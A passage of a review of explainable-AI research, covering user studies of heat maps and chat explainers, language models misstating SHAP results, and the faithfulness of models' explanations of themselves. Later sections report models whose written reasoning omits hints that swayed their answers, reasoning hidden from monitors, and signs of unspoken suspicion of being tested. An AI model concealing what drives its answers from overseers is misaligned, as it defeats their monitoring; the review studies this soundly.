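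Studies from 2026 still use very different tasks, and some of them can't show whether people understand the network. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings don't measure whether the students could predict the network's answers. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named an object from a heat map and a partly masked photograph. This tests whether the map covers the recognisable parts of the object, not whether people can predict the network's answers.

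*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Its 200 participants saw photographs with at least two objects and had to say which object, if any, a map was explaining. A method that highlights the same things for every class would fail this test. But the objects are in different places, so the test doesn't cover the harder case where the same place could support either answer.

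In two other studies, people predict the model's answers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction as successful if it matches the network's label, even when the label is wrong, and scores separately whether people recognised the bird. This keeps knowledge of birds from being counted as understanding of the network. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a simulated time-series classifier whose true reasons are known. Different groups see heat maps that overlap with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then predict the classifier's answers. Researchers can't set a map's correctness this way with real networks, and two explanation methods usually differ in appearance as well as faithfulness.

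Some researchers use language models in place of human participants because they are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested this on text classifiers and found that when the class names were visible, concept-based explanations improved the language models' predictions only slightly. This is probably because the language models mostly classified the text themselves and gave their own label as the prediction. People do much the same when they recognize a husky in an image and expect the network to label it a husky.

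## Does conversation help when the explanation stays the same?

Someone who can't tell what a bright patch on a heat map means might do better if they could ask about it. The experiments by Akula and colleagues can't show whether asking helps, because the people who had a dialogue also had a different kind of explanation. A cleaner test shows everyone the same LIME or Grad-CAM picture and lets only some of them ask about it, so the picture can't be the reason if those people do better.

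### Fifteen minutes with a hidden expert

Zhang and colleagues ran this test in 2023 with 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore, nearly half of them from the humanities and social sciences. Participants first answered five questions, each about a different photograph that three networks had given the same label. They saw one map per network and had to choose, from the maps alone, which network would be most accurate on new images. The networks were a Swin Transformer, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which correctly label about 84%, 72% and 57% of a standard set of images. Half of the participants saw LIME maps and half saw Grad-CAM maps. Participants also rated the explanations on seven-point scales.

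Everyone then got a screen with another photograph, its label, its map, and short descriptions of the network and the explanation method. Half could type questions into a chat box. They believed that software was replying, but it was a human expert. The other half had the same screen with a 15-minute timer, which matched the average length of the chats. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again:

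| | LIME, chat | LIME, reading | Grad-CAM, chat | Grad-CAM, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right network | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Felt understanding | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 |
| Ease of use | 4.48 → 5.28 | 4.87 → 4.48 | 4.71 → 5.58 | 4.36 → 4.70 |
| Intention to use | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 |
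| Trust | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

(Usefulness, ease of use and intention to use together make up what Zhang and colleagues call acceptance.)

Every measure rose in the chat groups. The readers' results changed little, though they found the explanations slightly less useful than before. For both methods, accuracy improved by 12 percentage points more in the chat group than among the readers, or about 0.6 of a question out of five.

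The choice of explanation method seems to have mattered more than the conversation. Before the conversations, people with Grad-CAM chose the right network about 82% of the time, while people with LIME did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Even after 15 minutes with an expert, the LIME group scored far below where the Grad-CAM group had started. The study wasn't designed to compare the two methods, so the size of this gap may depend on the photographs. Despite the gap, both groups initially rated their own understanding at a little over 4 out of 7.

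### What people asked

The 60 people in the chat groups asked 397 questions. Of these, 95 were about what explanation methods are, 91 about how they work, 85 about the basics of machine learning, and 68 about how well networks perform and where people use them. Another 42 asked for other explanations or comparisons between methods, and only 16 were about how to read the picture. A good written introduction could have answered most of the 397 questions.

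Some of the confusion was hard to foresee, though. Several people thought the heat map showed actual heat, and one asked how the network could measure the temperature of an animal in a photograph. Others took LIME to be part of the network that classified the image. The experts could clear this up in a single reply. A sentence on the screen would have done so too, but Zhang and colleagues often couldn't have predicted what people would ask. Conversation has an advantage here because it brings out misunderstandings that the designer of a fixed display didn't anticipate.

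The readers got no such help and had only the same short descriptions to reread for 15 minutes. The study therefore shows that an expert's help is better than rereading, but it doesn't show that a conversation is better than the same answers in writing.

### What the right choice measured

Zhang and colleagues chose photographs for which the more accurate networks had more reasonable maps. They counted a map as reasonable if it highlighted several features that distinguish the class and little else. For a Siamese cat, for example, the most accurate network's map covered both the head and the body, while another network's map extended into the background.

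This design is a fair test of whether people can use a map that contains useful information, which was the aim. But people can always answer correctly by choosing the network with the most sensible map, even if they don't know what LIME or Grad-CAM computes. Outside the experiment, this rule fails whenever a poor network has a tidy map, and some methods draw tidy outlines even for a network with random weights. A harder test would include photographs on which the worst network had the best-looking map, and would let people answer that they can't tell from the maps.

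The trust ratings have a similar problem, because all four questions were about the explanation method, such as how competent and dependable it was. The rise from 4.15 to 4.92 therefore means that people trusted LIME more, not the network itself. Whether that trust was justified depends on how faithful LIME was to these networks, which the study didn't measure. A friendly and knowledgeable expert might have raised trust in an unfaithful method just as much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the trust was misplaced. Researchers could do so with the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed, by secretly making the maps worse and seeing whether trust still rose.

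### Replacing the expert with software

A human expert can't sit behind every heat map. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, built a chat model called EMCEE to do the expert's job. They started with LLaVA-1.5, a general model that handles both images and text. The 60 conversations from the earlier study were too few to train it on, so the model produced its own training data in a loop:

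1. The model writes 2,000 conversations, 500 each about LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP.
2. A filter removes the answers that it classes as false.
3. The researchers train the model on the rest, and the new version writes the next 2,000 conversations.

Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds. Models that learn from their own writing tend to become repetitive, so they made the model less likely to reuse words. A language model gives each possible next word a score z, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. They set T to 1.2 but raised it to 2.3 for words that had already appeared in that round's conversations. If a new word and a used word both have a score of 2.3, the new one is about 2.5 times as likely.

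The filter was a small language model trained on 1,500 sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, half true and half false. It classified 79.5% of unseen sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If 300 of every 1,000 answers are false and the filter recognises true and false ones equally well, it removes about 239 false answers and 144 true ones. About 10% of the remaining answers are still false, so the model trained on them still learns from some errors. The filter also checks only general facts, so it would miss an answer that was true of Grad-CAM but irrelevant to the picture under discussion.

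Sixty new participants took the same kind of test as in the earlier study. Twenty chatted with EMCEE, 20 chatted with the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 had only the screen and the timer. Each group was split across four explanation methods, with five people per method. Each person answered five questions, so a difference of 4 percentage points between these sets of five people amounts to one answer.

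| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right network, LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Right network, Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Right network, Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| Right network, SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |
| Average change in felt understanding | −0.05 | +0.80 | +1.30 |
| Average change in trust | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.88 |

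Averaged over the four methods, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 with reading. The overall pattern matches the hidden-expert study, but there are too few answers per method to show which methods benefit most from conversation. For example, EMCEE's 16-point gain with LIME amounts to four more correct answers out of 25.

The EMCEE paper's test of whether trust changed differently between the groups can't be right as published. It gives F(1, 116) = 43.7, exactly the figure in the 2023 paper. The second number in the brackets, which depends on how many people took part, should be 48 for 60 people in 12 cells, as it is in most of the EMCEE paper's other tests. A value of 116 fits the 2023 study, which had 120 people in four cells, so the figure was probably copied over by mistake. Average trust still rose more with EMCEE, but the paper reports no valid test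 of that difference.

Three raters checked 30 of EMCEE's replies and found 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for LLaVA-1.5. Participants asked about nine questions each, so a typical EMCEE user probably got one or two false answers. Trust still rose about as much as it did after a chat with a human expert. It rose by 0.65 points for LIME and 1.10 for Grad-CAM with EMCEE, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 with the expert.

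### Ratings also rise without a conversation

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study in which 128 people rated seven visual explanations, including LIME, SHAP and a heat map, with and without a fixed text written by a language model. Participants could not ask questions. On five-point scales, adding the text raised self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. As a share of the scale, these gains are about half of those in the hidden-expert study. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that text without conversation could account for much of the rise in ratings.

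Truss and colleagues didn't test people's understanding. Some of the text also came close to advertising. For example, the explanation of a heat map for a circuit board ended with the result that such maps had helped inspectors detect 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a reason to think well of heat maps, but it doesn't show that the prediction for this board is right.

### Chat against written answers

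Unlike the hidden-expert study, the bicycle-rental study by Kruschel and colleagues included a group that got the same help in writing. This group received a fixed page of questions and answers, based largely on what people had asked in a pretest, so the page could address common misunderstandings in advance.

The explanations in this study were also more dependable than LIME, because Kruschel and colleagues used a model that people can read directly. Its plots show each feature's actual contribution to the prediction. Sparse training data gave the model visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without the chat or the page, for a bonus of up to £8.

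| | Chat | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals per hour) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups clearly beat the model, with an average error of 99.3 across all participants. But there was no group without an explanation, so this result can't be attributed to the chat or the page. Participants already knew that few people cycle in a gale, and the feedback during practice would have taught them to correct the model's worst predictions.

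None of the differences between the groups was significant. The published test results imply that the chat's true effect on understanding, relative to the written answers, could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of 15. This range includes the 12-point gain from the hidden-expert study, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, a very large advantage for the chat is unlikely.

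Participants made modest use of the chat, and Kruschel and colleagues also suggest that the task may have been too simple to raise many questions. They plan a larger study that includes a group without help and a model that people can't read directly. No full follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Choosing which explanation to see

One study, *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), found that dialogue worked better than a written version of the same content. In it, 200 laypeople learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions in a list and got the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a report. The answers included LIME's ranking of the features, changes that would flip the prediction, and what would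 happen if a single feature changed.

Participants predicted the model's answers for the same set of people before the explanations and again at the end. The two groups scored similarly at the start, but the group with the menu scored higher at the end (p = 0.004). A randomly chosen participant from the menu group would outscore one from the other group about 65% of the time. The published p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still significant.

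The groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were. So the menu improved measured understanding but not these ratings. Truss and colleagues found that their fixed text improved such ratings, but they did not test understanding.

The result comes from only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who dropped out, rushed or failed the attention checks. They also excluded anyone who justified an answer with "Work Life Balance", a made-up feature that the model didn't use. This last rule is questionable in a study of understanding because it removes people who misunderstood the model. The remaining groups were nearly equal in size (53 and 54), so the exclusions probably affected both about equally, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were comparable. The menu also gave no significant advantage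 during the learning phase, when people made predictions right after seeing the explanations.

A menu can't detect that someone has misunderstood a heat map, so the benefit must come from something simpler, perhaps from letting people choose what to read or read it in small portions. A report with expandable sections might work just as well.

Which explanations people chose to read may also matter. The 15 people who improved most asked about the effect of changing a single feature more often than the 15 who improved least. This type of explanation is closer to what they had to predict in the test than a ranking of features is, but both groups rated it the least useful.

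### Learning what an explanation can't show

More conversation doesn't necessarily correct a misreading. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants studied three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how an applicant's score would change with each feature. They usually understood what an explanation showed, but they also drew conclusions it couldn't support. For example, all nine took the shape of the curves as a sign of which features had mattered most.

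The interviewers then let participants use an ordinary chat system, which answered each question by retrieving a suitable explanation. Participants often kept their misreadings. One person thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones, and still believed this after reading about SHAP's ranking. The system had provided the right information but had not pointed out that the earlier conclusion was unfounded.

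Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat system that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, one version only explains why, while a fuller version also shows an explanation that does answer it. In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP or the curves, along with a short note or one of the two chats. The chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then took a test on new applicants, without the chat. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information needed.

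| | Note only | Chat that explains limits | Chat that also shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chat that only explains limits is the relevant one here, because it leaves the explanation unchanged. It raised scores on the unanswerable SHAP questions by 21 points. If people had merely learned to say "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the answerable questions, but they did better. The curves are less clear. The published overall scores imply that accuracy on the answerable questions fell slightly with this chat, from about 76% to 72%, so some people may have become too cautious. (These two figures are uncertain, because the overall scores for SHAP don't match their parts.)

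The chat groups also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10 for people who had only the note. The system's list of common misreadings came partly from the same interviews that used similar questions. A written list of those misreadings might also have worked, but no group had one.

People who used the limits-only chat with SHAP rated the explanation as less detailed than people who had only the note did. That is a sensible reaction to learning what a chart leaves out, and a better kind of result than a rise in trust, although it would lower the chat's score on a satisfaction questionnaire.

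### Why the results differ

| Study | What the comparison group had | Use of the dialogue | Advantage on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden expert | the same screen | about 15 minutes | 12 points |
| EMCEE | the same screen | about 9 questions | 19 points |
| Kruschel and colleagues | written answers to common questions | optional, and modest | none detected |
| Mindlin and colleagues | the same answers in one report | the only way to see explanations | higher score in 65% of pairs |
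| Xuan and colleagues, limits only | a short note | at least 10 questions | 18 to 21 points on unanswerable questions |

The most important difference between the studies is the comparison group. Conversation did clearly better than a screen or note that left people's questions unanswered. When the comparison group got written answers, one study detected no benefit from conversation and another found one, but in the second study the comparison group had to read a long report all at once. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting the right information in manageable amounts, whether or not people ask for it. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the transcript of someone else's conversation, so that they read the same kind of answers without having asked the questions.

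The studies also differ in how much people used the dialogue. In the hidden-expert study the conversation took up the whole session, and Xuan and colleagues required participants to ask questions. Kruschel and colleagues let participants decide whether to use the chat, as an employer would. The positive results therefore mostly reflect the benefit of using a chat, while the null result reflects the benefit of having one available, which will be smaller if most people ignore it.

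Participants had more to ask about in some studies than in others. Someone who thinks a heat map shows temperature needs help before they can use it. Participants in the rental study had already been given a tutorial on the plots, and most people know roughly how weather affects cycling. Their test was also harder in a way that matters for justified trust, because they had to say where the model went wrong, while participants in the hidden-expert and EMCEE studies only had to recognise the network with the most sensible maps.

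Finally, a poor explainer can make conversation look useless. Similar groups of people discussed the same pictures with either EMCEE or LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy rose by 21 points with EMCEE but only 8 with LLaVA-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced TalkToModel's language software. Their replacement also cut the turns people needed for each correct answer from 2.70 to 1.32. A null result for one chat system may therefore be weak evidence about a better one.

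## Does conversation report the model truthfully?

The experiments on conversation mostly tested what people learned from the replies, not whether the replies described the network accurately. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what the network has learned. Conversational explanations need the same test, and they can go wrong in more places because an answer goes through several steps before anyone reads it.

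### One question, step by step

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone with no checking account, who asks a chat explainer, "Did that count against me?" In a typical system, such as the first one that Xuan and colleagues built, a language model interprets the question and picks from a fixed set of explanation methods. Ordinary software then runs the chosen method on the bank's model, and the language model puts the result into words. Each step can introduce an error:

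1. **Reading the question.** The language model has to work out that "that" means the missing account and "me" means this applicant's row of data.
2. **Choosing the method.** The applicant needs a SHAP score for this one decision. If the language model fetches the ranking of features across all applicants, every number in the reply can be correct without answering the question.
3. **Running the method.** SHAP might find that the missing account slightly lowered the predicted risk. That score may still be a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant opened an account.
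4. **Wording the result.** The language model might write that the missing account counted against the applicant because the bank couldn't see how they handle money. This reverses the score and adds a reason that SHAP never gave.

Nguyen and colleagues measured some of these errors in SimXAI, their replacement for TalkToModel's language software. SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions. In longer conversations, it did so for 92.5% of questions about one model and 96% about another. When the researchers supplied the correct output by hand, that output fully supported 93.6% of SimXAI's replies about the first model and 91.5% about the second. If errors in choosing functions and wording replies are independent, about one in eight answers in the longer conversations contains at least one such error.

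These tests were small, with 71 questions from the longer conversations. The first score also counts only the choice of function, so a reply about the wrong applicant could pass. Neither score covers the third step, so SimXAI could get a perfect score while accurately repeating a misleading SHAP result.

TalkToModel's templates largely prevent wording errors, but reproducing a number exactly doesn't help much if the parser has misinterpreted the question.

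### Wording that changes the reasons

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested the wording step on a larger scale. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. They received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, including whether each feature had counted for or against the person. The table shows how often the explanations were right when they gave a feature's value, direction or rank:

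| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The direction scores of the two small models are worse than they look. The published error rates imply that about 40% of the features had counted in the person's favour, so a program that blamed every feature for the refusal would have scored about 60%. The small models wrongly blamed 51% to 59% of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

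The missing checking account is a real example from this loan data, where it counted in applicants' favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical" and having no savings. GPT-4o mini never described any of these effects correctly, while the two best models did so 80% to 94% of the time.

When nothing in the SHAP results supported the decision, some models made up a reason. Two of them presented favourable features as risks, for example by writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had few. It also blamed some students' poor health, although its instructions stated that the prediction hadn't used health.

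These errors affected women more than men. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini nearly always described it as a drawback. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Yang and colleagues found that people read their own expectations into a heat map. In a dialogue-based explanation, a language model writes the usual expectations into the text itself, and the reader has no highlighted part of the image, such as snow in the background, that could contradict the explanation.

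Software can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, and software compares them with the SHAP table and requests corrections. This comparison would catch the reversed checking account but not an invented explanation of why long loans are risky, because a SHAP table doesn't include reasons.

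Other measures don't even detect when an explanation reverses the direction of a feature's effect. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinicians, the written explanations covered 94.2% of the total SHAP score. But coverage depends on which features the text mentions, so it would be just as high if the text got the direction of every effect wrong. The explanations also scored 0.793 for "sensemaking", compared with 0.270 for the SHAP output alone.

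### Models that explain themselves

In all these systems, one program explains another, and readers can check the wording of the explanation against the SHAP table. When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the same language model produces both the answer and the explanation, and there is no similar table to check the explanation against.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are truthful by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint mattered, and a truthful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the hint, only one mentioned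 it. The others gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, but this working often leaves out what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

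These tests count omissions, but reasoning that leaves out a hint might still be accurate about everything else and could help someone predict the model's next answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help others predict how the models will respond when the input changes. However, about 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and 15% of those from two very small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

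A planted hint is also an unusually simple cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point to a training method for more faithful reasoning that gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their software, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for odd behaviour, edits the prompt, and reruns the model to see whether the behaviour stops. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

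Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there was no sign that a model had inside knowledge of itself. The researchers ran this comparison on only two small models, and earlier studies of the question disagree. If the result holds for larger models, a chatbot's account of its own answer deserves about as much trust as a well-informed guess by another chatbot.

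Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team worries about this because models now do more of their work without showing it in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that problems are harder to catch in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in an earlier model's.

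### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can bypass the model's own account and try to translate its internal activity. At each point in a text, the state of one layer of a language model is a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model as a pair. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second gets only the English and has to recover the activation. Their joint score is

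score = 1 − (average squared error of the recovered activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A perfect recovery scores 1, and the three Claude models they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not reward true statements. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can pick out an activation without describing it correctly. If the first copy wrote "Tuesday" whenever the activation concerned snow, the second could learn the code and recover the activation well.

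Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for secret codes of this kind and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning. But a milder version of the problem remains. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The detail was false but related to the passage, and false claims of this kind helped the second copy more than unrelated ones did.

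Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common such claims are. In the four versions that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims either had no support in the original passage or contradicted it. One explanation of a passage that included a singer's real name gave three different wrong names. However, a second language model that saw only the explanations could correctly answer 79% to 86% of questions about features such as the passage's topic and grammar.

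The 76% to 93% range overstates how much is false, because a true claim can count as unsupported. If a model is about to write "rabbit" to complete a rhyme, a correct report of that plan counts as unsupported because the word isn't in the passage yet. The trend during training is more worrying. When Lek and colleagues trained new versions on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as recovery of the activations improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude versions. Better recovery didn't make the text more truthful in either study. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), it also doesn't guarantee a better account of behaviour.

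Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur at neighbouring points in the text, and confirm findings by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

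Karvonen and colleagues are more sceptical. They found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the published case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. In their own test, a language model predicted the effects of prompt edits from the conversation. Giving it access to these explanations, or to two other tools that read activations, did not improve its predictions. The explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

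Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitoring. Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Running the counterfactual

One advantage of dialogue over a single heat map is that people can ask what would change the answer and have the software test it. Suppose the chat explainer attributes the refusal to the loan's 48-month length. The applicant can ask about 18 months, and the software can rerun the bank's model with only that number changed. This doesn't involve a LIME or SHAP result, so it removes the third source of error. The language model could still misread the question or misreport the outcome, but a template can report an outcome as short as "approved".

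This advantage comes more from access to the model than from conversation. A developer with a heat map can edit the photograph and rerun the classifier. A chat lets someone who can't program do the same kind of test, provided that it runs the model. If a language model only predicts that 18 months would be enough, the applicant has to check that prediction too.

The explanation also has to be specific enough to test. "The loan was too long" can be tested by shortening the loan, but "your finances looked unstable" doesn't identify what to change. Each edit should change only one feature, which is hard when features are correlated, as age and years of employment are. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points.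 They also excluded behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

An edit that doesn't change the model's answer is harder to interpret, because the model may still use the feature that was edited. The wolf classifier that needs either the snow or the face gives the same answer when only the snow is removed, but it uses the snow when the face is hidden. The applicant would have to test combinations of changes to discover this kind of dependence.

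Some explanations concern a state that no single edit can isolate, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. More realistic prompts tended to reduce the signs, as expected if the suspicion were real. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. Anthropic acknowledges in *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, that it can't directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate.

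## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Few people who read an explanation can check whether it describes the model accurately, but they still have to decide whether to follow the model's advice. He et al. suspect that explanations mostly make people follow the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### Why an explanation might persuade

An explanation is a less reliable reason to trust an answer when it comes from software than when it comes from a person. People who can give reasons for an answer usually know more than those who can't, but LIME can highlight a few words or image patches for any answer, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong one. An explanation helps people catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong.

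People also tend to feel that they know how something like a bicycle works until they have to explain it, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who read SHAP scores. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how they had done. After each stage, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7:

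| Stage | 107 online workers | 40 people supervised by video |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without SHAP | 4.33 | not tested |
| Predictions with SHAP | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online workers got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Answering the questions did not lower the online workers' confidence in their understanding, but after seeing their results, they rated it lower than they had before seeing any SHAP scores.

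The study is weaker evidence that SHAP caused the illusion. The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and SHAP added just 0.42. Nobody took the test without SHAP, so participants may have learned something from SHAP. Doing poorly on a hard test might also lower anyone's rating of their own understanding.

If explanations persuade by looking competent and feeling easy to follow, more fluent explanations should persuade more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent, humanlike text could worsen people's tendency to defer to machines. On this view, a chat could mislead people more than a heat map, even if both draw on the same SHAP scores.

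### Highlighted words and written reasons

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested fixed explanations on more than 1,500 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with LIME highlighting the words that had influenced the AI. Others answered logic questions from a law school admission test and saw short written arguments for the AI's answer. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, so wrong answers also came with arguments.

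The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the two together had a chance of beating either one alone. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

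On the beer reviews and the law questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects offset each other. On the book reviews, however, LIME highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and 30% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the law questions. Explanations may do little harm when people can see the right answer for themselves.

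Few participants said they used explanations to check the AI. The researchers analysed comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations, and 138 mentioned using them. Only 17 described checking the AI's reasoning, and 29 said the highlights helped them read faster.

### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the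 time:

| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Highlighted bone in a chest X-ray is a less obvious clue that a model is flawed than highlighted snow in a photo of a husky.

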